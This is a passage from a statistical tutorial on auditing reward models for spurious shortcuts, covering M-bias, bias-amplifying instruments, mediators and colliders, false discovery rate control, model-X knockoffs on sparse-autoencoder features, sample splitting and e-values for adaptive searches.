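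Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, largely agree with Rubin about what to do in practice. M-bias is a product of four effects, while ordinary confounding is a product of two, so M-bias is much smaller when the effects are weak. They also doubt that the hidden causes are often independent. In the seat-belt example, income and family background probably influence both attitudes. If the two hidden causes have a correlation of 0.2, and a, b and c are also 0.2, adjusting reduces the bias by 29%. If the covariate is both a confounder and a collider, and all six effects in the diagram are 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. They conclude that adjusting for all pre-treatment covariates is reasonable in linear systems except in extreme cases.

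Pearl accepted Ding and Miratrix's algebra but not their conclusion. In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix* (2015), he put M-bias at 21% to 33% of the confounding bias that an analyst might hope to remove by adjusting when the relevant correlations are 0.2 to 0.3, and at 94% to 137% when they are 0.6 to 0.7. These figures are somewhat too high. Ding and Miratrix's formula gives 20% to 30% and 69% to 92%, which still supports his point that the two biases are comparable when the effects are strong. He also noted that their argument about correlated causes depends on the signs. If the correlation between the hidden causes is −0.2 instead of 0.2, adjusting increases the bias by about 13%.

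For an audit, this favours adjusting for variables that precede the response unless there is a specific reason to suspect a collider. Many properties of a prompt share causes, such as its topic and the user's expertise, and these causes are unlikely to be exactly independent. A covariate would be suspicious if it correlated strongly with both the response and the reward but had no plausible effect on either.

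Some cases have no good answer. If the reward model also responds to the length of the prompt, leaving prompt length out of the analysis leaves a confounding path open:

list ← number of parts → prompt length → reward

Adjusting for it closes this path but opens the M-shaped one. Cinelli and colleagues show that neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted analysis recovers the true effect, and that deciding which is closer requires assumptions about the strength of the hidden causes. The auditor can try a range of plausible strengths and report how much the estimate changes.

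### The model that wrote the response

Many datasets contain responses from several language models, some of which use lists far more than others. Suppose a developer assigned these writers to prompts at random. If the writer affected the reward only through its use of lists, its identity would be an instrument. Suppose also that how-to questions invite lists and raise the reward, that nobody recorded the type of question, and that lists have no effect:

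writer → list ← how-to question → reward

With the variables scaled as before, let α be the effect of the type of question on list use, β its effect on the reward, and γ the effect of the writer on list use. The bias changes as follows:

1. Without adjustment, the coefficient for list use equals its correlation with the reward, αβ.
2. The writer accounts for γ² of the variance in list use. Holding the writer fixed leaves a variance of 1 − γ².
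3. The covariance between list use and the reward is still αβ, because the writer has no connection to the type of question and no other route to the reward.
4. The coefficient is this covariance divided by the remaining variance, αβ / (1 − γ²).

With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the bias rises from 0.20 to 0.20/0.36, or 0.56. The variation in list use that came from differences between writers was harmless, because those differences were unrelated to the question. Removing that variation raises the share of the variance that comes from question type from 16% to 44%.

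*On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2010) shows that adjusting for an instrument in a linear model enlarges any existing confounding bias. An auditor who keeps only one writer's responses to make the sample more uniform can amplify the bias by accident. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in epidemiology, where restricting a study by the value of an instrument amplifies the remaining confounding.

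But the writer's identity is unlikely to be a pure instrument. A writer that uses more lists may also give better answers, which would make the writer's identity a confounder, and its general style may also affect the reward. Fein and colleagues tested whether rewards correlate with how much more typical a response is of one language model's writing than of others'. They suggest that reward models trained on many responses from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families may reward those families' recognisable styles. In detectors of malicious prompts, the dataset a prompt came from can likewise act as both an instrument and a confounder.

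Let δ be the writer's effect on the reward by routes other than lists. The bias is then αβ + γδ without adjustment, and still αβ / (1 − γ²) with it. If all the effects are positive, adjusting helps only when

δ > αβγ / (1 − γ²)

With the numbers above, δ has to exceed 0.44 for adjusting to reduce the bias. If δ is 0.1, adjusting raises the bias from 0.28 to 0.56. If it is 0.5, adjusting lowers the bias slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56. A strong predictor of the treatment is therefore worth including only if it has a strong effect of its own on the reward. Pearl recommends choosing covariates by their importance for the outcome and discarding those that strongly affect the treatment but barely affect the outcome. Neither the Bross ranking nor double selection reliably does this.

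Reward models are not linear, and the rule is weaker outside linear models. Pearl gives nonlinear examples in which adjusting for an instrument reduces the bias, and others in which it creates bias where none existed. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, proved that amplification also occurs in a wide class of nonlinear models. It occurs, for example, when the instrument and the hidden confounder both make the treatment more likely, neither changes the size of the other's effect on the treatment, and the confounder raises the outcome. They also drew a million random sets of probabilities for yes-or-no variables, and adjusting made the estimate worse in about 68% of them. In one of their counterexamples, the true effect is 0.0150, and adjusting improves the estimate only from 0.0173 to 0.0172.

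It is less clear how often an amplifier does serious damage in practice. In *Effects of adjusting for instrumental variables on bias and precision*, Myers, Rassen and colleagues (2011) simulated epidemiological studies with instruments, confounders and "near-instruments" that weakly affect the outcome. Adjusting for an instrument or near-instrument could increase both bias and variance, but in most of their scenarios the increase was small compared with the total error. They advise researchers to prioritize reducing unmeasured confounding, even at the risk of adjusting for an instrument.

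Stokes, Steele and Shrier (2020), in *Causal Simulation Experiments*, argue that some earlier simulations understated the problem because they strengthened the hidden confounder without holding the variance of the treatment constant. The treatment then varied more, so the amplifier explained a smaller share of its variance and increased the bias less. In their own simulation, the true effect was 0.7, and ten measured covariates accounted for 90% of the variance in a hidden confounder. Adjusting for all ten still increased the bias from 0.43 to 0.73, and nearly 65% of the adjusted estimates had the wrong sign.

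Their analysis also provides a warning sign. In a linear regression, the amplification factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the treatment's variance that the covariates explain. An auditor can calculate it without knowing anything about the hidden confounder. If line breaks, paragraph length and other features explain 90% of the variance in list use, the factor is 10, and a bias of 0.02 from leftover confounding grows to 0.2. A high R² means that the estimate depends heavily on almost no confounding being left. It doesn't prove that adjusting is harmful, because the same covariates may also have removed a lot of confounding.

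### How adjusting for length hides an effect

Suppose that adding a worked example makes an answer 80 words longer on average, and that a reward model gives 0.005 points per word but nothing for the example itself:

example → length → reward

Adding an example raises the reward by 0.4 points, but the estimated effect is zero if the auditor adjusts for length. That estimate is correct for the narrower question of whether examples affect the reward apart from making answers longer. It would mislead someone who wanted to know what RLHF will encourage, since a language model could gain 0.4 points by adding an example to each answer.

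Dropping word count from the covariates may not solve the problem because, as Cinelli and colleagues point out, adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator. Sentence count, paragraph count and estimated reading time all depend on length. A list of 500 candidate features probably contains several such variables, and adjusting for them all could remove almost the entire effect.

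Adjusting for length can also give the wrong answer to the narrower question. Suppose the reward model scores neither examples nor length, but does reward answers that cover the question thoroughly. Thorough answers are also longer, and nobody has measured thoroughness:

example → length ← thoroughness → reward

Length is now a collider. Among answers of equal length, those with examples have fewer words left to cover the question. If each arrow has a standardised effect of 0.5, and examples and thoroughness are unrelated, the same regression formula gives an adjusted coefficient of −0.125/0.75, or −0.17, so examples would appear to lower the model's score.

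Epidemiologists ran into this problem in studies of smoking during pregnancy. Smokers' babies had a higher risk of death overall, but among babies with low birth weight, smokers' babies had the lower risk. Cinelli and colleagues explain how this could happen without smoking being beneficial. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do birth defects and malnutrition. If the mother of a low-weight baby did not smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

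Correcting the reward model itself for length also causes problems. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which two methods of reducing the correlation between length and reward also lowered the models' accuracy at predicting human preferences. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. The extra words apparently included content that people wanted, so correcting for length made the model worse at detecting it.

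### What the data cannot decide

Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025) warn in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* that selection algorithms cannot always distinguish colliders or mediators from confounders without prior knowledge.

M-bias and confounding can produce the same correlations. Under M-bias with all four effects at 0.6, prompt length has a correlation of 0.36 with both list use and reward, while list use and reward are uncorrelated. The same three correlations would arise if prompt length were a confounder that raised list use by 0.36 and reward by 0.41, while lists lowered reward by 0.15. The confounding would then cancel out the true effect of lists on reward.

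The unadjusted estimate of zero is correct if the causes form an M, and the adjusted estimate of −0.15 is correct if prompt length is a confounder. With normally distributed variables, we could never distinguish these two cases by collecting a larger sample of the same three measurements. Confounding that exactly cancelled the effect would be a coincidence, but in a finite sample a near-cancellation looks the same.

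Instruments are also hard to identify from data. Even a perfect instrument correlates with the treatment and the outcome, and usually still correlates with the outcome when the treatment is held fixed. Pearl notes that if the confounder is unmeasured and the treatment is continuous, any data that fit a model with an instrument also fit a model in which the same variable directly affects the outcome.

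The following table separates what an auditor can check in the data from what has to come from elsewhere.

| Suspected role | What the data can show | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Collider by selection | Whether the gap in score differs between the texts that were kept and the full collection | How the sample was chosen, if the discarded texts are no longer available |
| Collider before the response | How far the estimate moves when the covariate is added | Whether the covariate affects the response or the reward, or only shares causes with them |
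| Instrument | How much of the variation in the feature it explains | Whether it can reach the reward by any other route |
| Mediator | How much of the estimated effect disappears after adjustment | Whether the feature changes the covariate or the covariate changes the feature |

Auditors are often better placed than epidemiologists to get this knowledge, because software produced much of their data. A developer's records may show which model wrote each response, what instructions it was given and which filter removed other responses. An auditor who can run the model can also test the direction of an effect. Length is at least partly a mediator if asking for examples makes the answers longer, and a possible confounder if asking for longer answers produces more examples, and the same model can show both effects.

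A known instrument, such as the coin toss in the earlier hidden-instruction example, is a bad covariate but can help detect hidden confounding. Pearl suggests estimating the effect of lists with and without adjusting for the coin toss. A change in the estimate is a sign of hidden confounding. If the estimate doesn't change, there is probably little confounding, but there may still be selection bias, which adjusting for an instrument does not affect.

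In a linear model, the size of the change even reveals the size of the confounding. Call the estimates before and after adjustment A and B. The confounding bias in A is

(B − A) × (1 − γ²) / γ²

If the estimates are 0.20 and 0.56 and γ is 0.8, this is 0.36 × 0.36/0.64, or about 0.20. The entire unadjusted estimate is then bias, and lists have no effect.

When a covariate's role is uncertain, Ding and colleagues recommend running the analysis with and without adjusting for it. One of their examples concerns the effect of at least seven years of education on the number of children a woman has, with birth in the first half of the year as the instrument. The estimate was 1.77 without adjusting for the instrument and 1.76 with adjustment, so bias amplification was not a concern. Such agreement does not rule out other biases, and the instrumental-variable estimate in the same study was 2.47. For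 variables that might be either confounders or mediators, Inoue and colleagues recommend reporting both results if the two analyses disagree.

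## Limiting false discoveries in a fixed list of candidates

Suppose an auditor tests 200 candidates, of which 10 are real, and reports every one with a p-value below 0.05. Each of the other 190 has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the auditor will report 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false findings on average. Even if the auditor also reports all 10 real ones, nearly half of the findings will be false. A stricter cutoff would remove most of the false findings along with some of the real ones. The right cutoff depends on which error rate the auditor wants to limit.

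### Two error rates

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of reporting at least one false finding. In this example, if the tests are independent, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁹⁰, or more than 99.99%.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false findings among all findings:

FDR = E[V / R]

The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of findings and V is the number of false ones. V/R counts as 0 if there are no findings. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed this rate as a less demanding target than the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding. If no candidate is real, every finding is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate can be much lower, because one false finding among 20 counts as 5% instead of as a full error.

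Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the false discovery rate in screening, where too many false leads would burden the confirmation stage. This suits an audit that follows up its candidates by editing texts, because little editing is wasted if one lead in ten is false. Controlling the family-wise rate is better if a single finding could lead to an expensive step, such as retraining a reward model.

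### The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable family-wise error rate by the number of tests. With 200 tests and a rate of 0.10, the auditor reports only candidates with p-values of at most 0.10/200 = 0.0005. The chance that any of the 190 null candidates passes is then at most 190 × 0.0005 = 9.5%, even if the tests are correlated.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the false discovery rate to q across m tests:

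1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest p-value with k × q / m.
3. Find the largest k at which the p-value is no higher than this cutoff.
4. Report the candidates with the k smallest p-values.

The table applies both procedures to 200 candidates at a rate of 0.10. The other 194 p-values are all above their cutoffs.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
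|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.0041 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |

Bonferroni keeps two candidates and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. If the fourth p-value had been 0.0022, it would have exceeded its cutoff, but Benjamini–Hochberg would still have kept that candidate because the fifth p-value meets its cutoff.

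The cutoffs follow from an estimate of the share of passing candidates that are false. At a cutoff of 0.0025, at most 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5 null candidates should pass by chance. Five candidates pass, so the estimated false share is 0.5/5, or 10%. Raising the cutoff to 0.0041 would admit a sixth candidate but raise the estimated share to 0.82/6, or 14%.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. At a rate of 0.05, Bonferroni kept three differences between the treatments. Their procedure also kept a fourth, the lower death rate, which had a p-value of 0.0095.

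The number of tests has to include every test the auditor ran. Testing 200 candidates separately on how-to questions, opinion questions and maths problems makes 600 tests, even if the auditor reports only the how-to results. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) notes that an analyst can instead control the false discovery rate separately within each group of tests. The overall rate then stays at the same level, as long as the groups are large and none consists only of null candidates.

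Discarding findings after the tests can also raise the false discovery rate. Suppose the procedure returns 20 findings, two of them false. The auditor discards 12 real ones because they are qualities the model should reward, such as accuracy. The remaining eight include both false findings, so 25% of the reported shortcuts are false, up from 10%. Removing such qualities from the list before testing is safer.

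### What correlated features do to the guarantee

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but text features tend to be correlated. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a small p-value for one null candidate must not make small p-values less likely for the others, as *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) explains. With one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics, the proof applies if no null candidate's statistic correlates negatively with any other candidate's, according to *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026). A shortcut search rarely meets these requirements. Bulleted lists tend to replace long paragraphs, which makes the two features negatively correlated, and auditors usually need two-sided tests because a feature may raise or lower the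 score.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a correction that works under any dependence, which divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 200 tests this sum is about 5.88, which lowers the threshold for the smallest p-value in the example to 0.000085. That p-value is 0.0001, and the corrected procedure keeps no candidates. Bonferroni, which also works under any dependence, keeps two. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes such worst-case methods as typically much less able to detect real effects than the uncorrected procedure.

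For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needed no correction for correlation between two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample found by GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, a hidden factor influences all the tests, and its extreme values push the null statistics away from zero and the statistics for real effects towards it. The false discovery rate in this example exceeds 0.0104, but the procedure should keep it at or below 0.01.

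That violation is small, but the proven upper bounds on the false discovery rate are loose. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) derives a bound that does not grow with the number of tests. For 200 candidates with 10 real ones and q = 0.10, Wei's bound is 0.61 and Benjamini and Yekutieli's older bound is 0.56, so neither rules out a list of findings that is mostly false on average.

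The share of false findings seems to be much lower on average in real data, but it varies widely between datasets. *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) applied the procedure at 0.10 to 1,000 datasets that combined real, correlated noise from gene measurements with simulated effects. The share averaged 8.0% overall, 27.1% in the fifth of datasets where it was highest, and 1.5% in the fifth where it was lowest. An auditor usually has one dataset and cannot tell from the findings whether its share is high or low.

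Sun also estimated the false share in individual datasets from how widely the test statistics were spread, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true shares. On a leukaemia dataset, the procedure made 1,579 findings at a nominal 10%, and Sun's method estimated that 54% were false. The method used thousands of genes to measure the spread, so it would probably be much less precise with 200 candidates. A cruder check is to shuffle the scores among the texts many times and rerun the tests each time. If most shuffles produce no findings but a few produce thirty, the candidates are correlated enough that a single audit could produce many false findings.

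### Correlates of a real shortcut

A more serious problem for an audit is that these tests count a feature as a true finding if it correlates with the reward, even if the reward model ignores it. Suppose a reward model scores length and ignores headings, but longer answers tend to have more headings. If length has a correlation of 0.4 with the reward and 0.3 with headings, headings will have a correlation of 0.12 with the reward. In a sample of 5,000 answers, the standard error is about 0.014, so the correlation is more than eight standard errors from zero. It would pass any of the corrections above, and a larger sample would make it more significant.

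Headings really are associated with the reward, so the test has made no mistake. It has tested the *marginal null*, which says that the score Y is unrelated to the feature Xⱼ:

P(Y | Xⱼ) = P(Y)

An auditor looking for shortcuts is more interested in the *conditional null*, which says that the feature has no association with the score given all the other features:

P(Y | Xⱼ, other features) = P(Y | other features)

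Headings violate the marginal null but satisfy the conditional null, because they say nothing more about the reward once length is known.

The choice of null hypothesis can determine whether an audit meets its false discovery target. Suppose 10 of the 200 candidates affect the score and 50 others only correlate with those 10. With enough data, marginal tests with Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.10 would find all 60, plus four or five of the remaining 140 by chance. About 7% of the findings would be false by the marginal definition and nearly 85% by the conditional one.

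Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) found in the simulations for *Panning for Gold* that marginal tests quickly exceeded the target false discovery rate for the conditional null as correlations between features rose. They acknowledge that a feature correlated with an important one can still help an analyst find it. But the relevant error rate is then the rate for groups of related features, and the analyst has calculated it for single features.

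Marginal tests can also miss features that matter. Suppose a classifier flags texts that contain exactly one of two phrases, and each phrase independently occurs in half the texts. Texts with the first phrase are flagged half the time, and so are texts without it. Neither phrase has a marginal association with the flag, although together they determine it.

Testing the conditional null by putting all the candidates into one regression can give badly wrong p-values. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a safety classifier blocks a text. With 500 cases and 200 features, a null feature got a p-value below 0.001 in 1.5% to 2.3% of runs, at least 15 times as often as it should. In another simulation, with 3,000 cases and 1,000 features, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to such p-values with a 10% target produced a false discovery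 rate above 50%.

### Model-X knockoffs

The *model-X knockoffs* method of Candès and colleagues tests the conditional null without p-values. It gives each feature a synthetic copy that has no effect on the score and keeps only features that predict the score clearly better than their copies do.

1. **Construction.** The auditor generates a copy of every feature without using the scores. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The copy of "headings" therefore has the same correlation with length as the real feature. Each copy should otherwise be as different as possible from its original, since a feature can't outperform an identical copy.
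2. **Importance.** The auditor fits one model to all the features and copies, for example a lasso with 400 variables for 200 candidates. The statistic for feature j is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient:

   Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|

   For a null feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
3. **Threshold.** Because null features are symmetric around zero, the number with W below −t indicates how many exceed t by luck. The auditor chooses the smallest t for which

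   (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

   and reports every feature with W of at least t.

Suppose that at t = 0.2, 32 features are above 0.2 and three are below −0.2. The estimated false share is (1 + 3)/32, or 12.5%, which is above the target of 10%. At t = 0.3, 24 features are above 0.3 and one is below −0.3, so the estimate is (1 + 1)/24, or 8.3%. If no smaller threshold qualifies, the auditor reports the 24 features.

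In the earlier example, length carries all the information about the reward, so neither headings nor their copy adds anything once length is in the model. Headings are then no more likely than their copy to get the larger coefficient.

The 1 in the numerator makes the method unsuitable for short lists of findings. The ratio can't fall to 0.10 unless at least ten features pass, so at that rate the method reports either ten or more features or none, and it could not report the five findings in the Benjamini–Hochberg example. With only 10 real shortcuts among 200 candidates, it could easily report none.

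The *conditional randomization test*, which Candès and colleagues also propose, can report any number of findings. It redraws one feature many times from its distribution given the others, and recalculates the feature's importance each time. The p-value is the share of all the importance values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. Reaching a p-value of 0.0005 takes at least 1,999 redraws, or about 400,000 for 200 candidates. In a simulation with 600 features, this test detected somewhat more real effects than knockoffs, but it took about three years of computing time, while knockoffs took six hours. Its p-values are correlated, so the earlier concerns about Benjamini–Hochberg apply.

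### Knockoffs on sparse-autoencoder features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to features inside Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The sparse autoencoder had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar tested the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 0.10, the threshold was W = 0.158, and 129 features passed.

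Choosing features by their activation doesn't bias the test, because the choice doesn't use the labels. But it excludes rare features, and the null hypothesis then conditions only on the 512 features kept, so a selected feature might merely correlate with one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out. Because the outcome was the human label, the study shows that the selected features are associated with a review's sentiment, but not that Pythia-70M uses them.

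Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the tested features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 25% figure is reasonable if the assumptions hold, but some of the other 75% may carry information that the data are too weak to detect. Enkhbayar also interprets features with strongly negative W as misleading, though under the method, some null features should have negative values by chance.

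Two other results add little support. The average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rejected ones, but a gap was inevitable because W determined the selection. A classifier fitted to the features reached 77.4% accuracy, but Enkhbayar measured this on the same sentences used to fit it. The study also used only one random seed, and a different set of random copies could change which features are selected.

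### How well the distribution of features must be known

Knockoffs make no assumption about how the score depends on the features, which is useful for a neural network, but they require knowing the joint distribution of the features. If the copies don't reproduce that distribution, a null feature may appear more important than its copy more than half the time, and the threshold will admit too many false findings.

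Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the features, but sparse-autoencoder features are far from normal. The feature with the third-highest W was zero on all but 5.2% of the sentences, while a normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the two would be easy to detect, which violates the requirement in the construction step. This error might raise or lower the number of false findings, and the study includes no test that would show which.

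In simulations with 800 cases and 1,500 features, Candès and colleagues found the method fairly robust to errors in the estimated correlations used to generate the copies. An estimate that was off by nearly 50% gave almost the same results as the true values. With an error of nearly 100%, the method detected about 20% fewer real effects but still kept false discoveries below the 10% target. These features really were normally distributed, but the team also used real genetic data, in which each feature is 0, 1 or 2, and false discoveries again stayed near or below the target. This is encouraging for yes-or-no text features, although text has stricter dependencies, such as a numbered list always being a list.

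Unscored texts are plentiful, which gives an auditor an advantage over a geneticist in estimating how features occur together. The auditor can also test the whole procedure as Candès and colleagues did with the genetic data, by keeping the real table of features, inventing a score that depends on ten of them, and counting how many others the method selects. If it selects too many, the copies are not good enough for that table.

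Even with a perfect distribution, the method may miss both features in a pair of near-duplicates, such as "elaboration" and "explanation". Candès and colleagues faced this problem in a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants from 4,913 people. They grouped highly correlated variants and tested one from each group, so each finding referred to a group. Their analysis made twice as many discoveries as the original one.

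The conditional null holds every other feature fixed, so testing it also has the problems of adjusting for mediators and colliders. If a feature that affects the reward is missing from the list, features correlated with it can still pass the test.

### Proposing and testing on the same data

Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the hypotheses are known in advance. An auditor violates this assumption by using the same scores to propose candidates and to test them. Suppose a program considers 2,000 features, none of them related to the score. About 20 will have p-values below 0.01 by luck. If the auditor puts only those 20 on the list and applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.10 to the same texts, all 20 will pass, because the largest of their p-values is below 0.10. If the auditor tested the 20 on new texts instead, and the tests were independent, the chance of any finding would be only 10%.

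Counting all 2,000 features as tests would fix the problem in this example, but it doesn't work when a language model proposes candidates after reading scored answers, because nobody knows how many patterns the model implicitly considered. The auditor can instead hide the scores from the model, as Ravuru and Srivastava hid the labels before applying Benjamini–Hochberg to their candidates. Alternatively, the auditor can use *sample splitting*, which means using some of the texts to propose candidates and the rest to test them.

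The split should keep all responses to a prompt and its near-copies on the same side. Otherwise a quirk of one prompt can produce a candidate on one side and appear to confirm it on the other. Before looking at the test scores, the auditor must also decide how to detect each feature, which covariates to adjust for and which statistical test to use.

Splitting the texts lowers the chance of detecting real effects, so it makes little sense when the scores played no part in writing the list. For example, if a real effect is expected to be 3.5 standard errors from zero in the full dataset, testing all 200 candidates on all the texts with a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0005 would detect it about 51% of the time. If the auditor instead uses half the texts to choose the 20 strongest candidates and the other half to test them at 0.10/20 = 0.005, the effect is expected to be only about 2.5 standard errors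 from zero in each half. It would pass both stages less than 30% of the time.

The split can be unequal. In the Crohn's disease study, Candès and colleagues used 20% of the people to choose which variant would represent each group. That choice needed less evidence than the final test.

Held-out data also give a fairer estimate of an effect's size. If the true effect is 0.10 points and the standard error is 0.04, a p-value below 0.0005 requires an estimate of about 0.14 or more. Every estimate that passes the cutoff is therefore at least 40% too large. An estimate from texts not used in the selection does not have this bias.

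A random split of the data protects only against chance findings. If how-to questions produce both lists and high rewards, they do so in both halves, and the false effect of lists will replicate almost perfectly. Repeating the test on a dataset with different prompts and writers is more informative, because the confounding may differ. A failure to replicate there is harder to interpret, since a real shortcut may apply only to some kinds of prompt.

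Even a well-replicated association can poorly predict what happens when someone changes the feature. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected sparse-autoencoder features on 7,063 prompts, using several methods including Benjamini–Hochberg, and evaluated them on 1,755 others. They then switched off single features inside four language models. When this had an effect, predictions based on association got its direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases, while predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small internal changes, got it right in 91% to 97%. The gap is probably this wide partly because the association-based predictions used only the last position in the text, while switching off a feature affected nearly all positions.

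A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a candidate fails and the auditor rewords it, changes how the program detects it and tests it again on the same texts, the list now depends partly on the test scores. If the number of rounds is known, the auditor can set aside a fresh portion of data for each one, but an open-ended search needs other methods, such as e-values.

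## Limiting false discoveries when the search adapts as it goes

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a list of candidates that the auditor wrote before seeing any results. A language-model agent auditing another model rarely works from such a list. It tests a few ideas, reads the results, then drops some, retests others and thinks of new ones, which can produce extra false findings.

### How an adaptive search goes wrong

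Retesting a feature until it passes raises the chance of a false positive, even if each test uses new data. Suppose a feature has no effect, and the agent tests it on a new batch of texts whenever the last result was inconclusive, up to five tests in total. The chance that at least one of the five p-values falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

Agents also reuse data. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built experiments from real databases in which a random treatment had no effect. They gave eleven language models ten rounds to analyse each experiment, and the models could change the covariates after seeing the estimated effect. The models' final 95% intervals excluded zero in 11.1% of experiments, compared with the nominal 5%. Their first analyses, chosen before seeing any outcomes, already had a rate of 7.5%, so the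 search added about 3.6 points.

The excess disappeared, with the rate at 6.8%, when He and colleagues made each model fix its analysis of a batch before they revealed that batch's outcomes. The timing made the difference, not the quality of the analyses. When they reran the same analyses on the complete data and kept the most significant one, the rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1% depending on the model.

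An adaptive search also has no fixed number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg cutoffs depend on that number, but an agent may decide when to stop based on what it has found so far.

### E-values as winnings from a bet

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain it as a bet. A sceptic pays one dollar for a contract that pays E dollars, where E is the e-value calculated from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, the contract pays at most one dollar on average, so a large payout is evidence against the null hypothesis.

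Suppose the null hypothesis is that a reward model is equally likely to prefer an answer with a list or the same answer without one. A sceptic starts with $1 and, before each pair is scored, bets half of their current money that the model will prefer the list version. A win multiplies their money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. These average to 1, so the bet is fair under the null hypothesis. After seven wins and one loss, the sceptic has $1 × 1.5⁷ × 0.5 = $8.54, so the e-value is 8.54.

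The sceptic can change the bet size from pair to pair, as long as they choose it before each result. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) rules out betting everything, because a single loss would leave nothing to bet with.

Ramdas and Wang use eight results like these to show why stopping rules matter. Suppose the order was two wins, a loss and then five wins. The p-value is 0.035 if the researcher planned to test eight pairs and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five wins in a row. Someone who has only the results can't tell which p-value is right, but the e-value is 8.54 under either plan.

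Because the average e-value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, the probability of an e-value of 1/α or more is at most α. In a continuing series of bets, the probability that the money *ever* reaches 1/α is also at most α, so the agent can check after every pair and stop whenever it likes. In exchange for this flexibility, the test is stricter. At the 5% level the sceptic needs $20, so $8.54 is not enough, although a p-value of 0.035 would have passed. An e-value below the threshold is still informative, and *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) compares an e-value of 16 to a gambler leaving a casino with 16 times the original stake.

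The e-values from successive batches multiply. If the first batch turns $1 into $3, and the sceptic stakes all of it on a second batch that multiplies it by 4, the combined e-value is 12. This is valid even if the second batch took place only because the first looked promising. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) describes how one team can follow up another's inconclusive result this way, with an experiment that nobody had planned.

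However, the agent has to count every batch. Leaving out losing batches is cherry-picking, and Ramdas and Wang warn that no method can draw valid conclusions from cherry-picked data alone.

### Turning p-values into e-values

Most standard tests produce p-values, which an auditor can convert with the formula

E = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses in advance. Under the null hypothesis, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of κp^(κ−1) over that range is exactly 1. The simpler formula 1/p would not work, because its average is infinite.

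| p-value | E with κ = 0.5 | E with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 | 317 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A smaller κ increases the e-value more when results are strong and reduces it more when they are weak. With κ = 0.5, three batches with p-values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 give e-values of 3.54, 5 and 7.07, whose product is 125. A fourth batch with a p-value of 0.64 would have an e-value of 0.625, reducing the product to 78.

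### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their e-BH procedure limits the false discovery rate to α among K hypotheses:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
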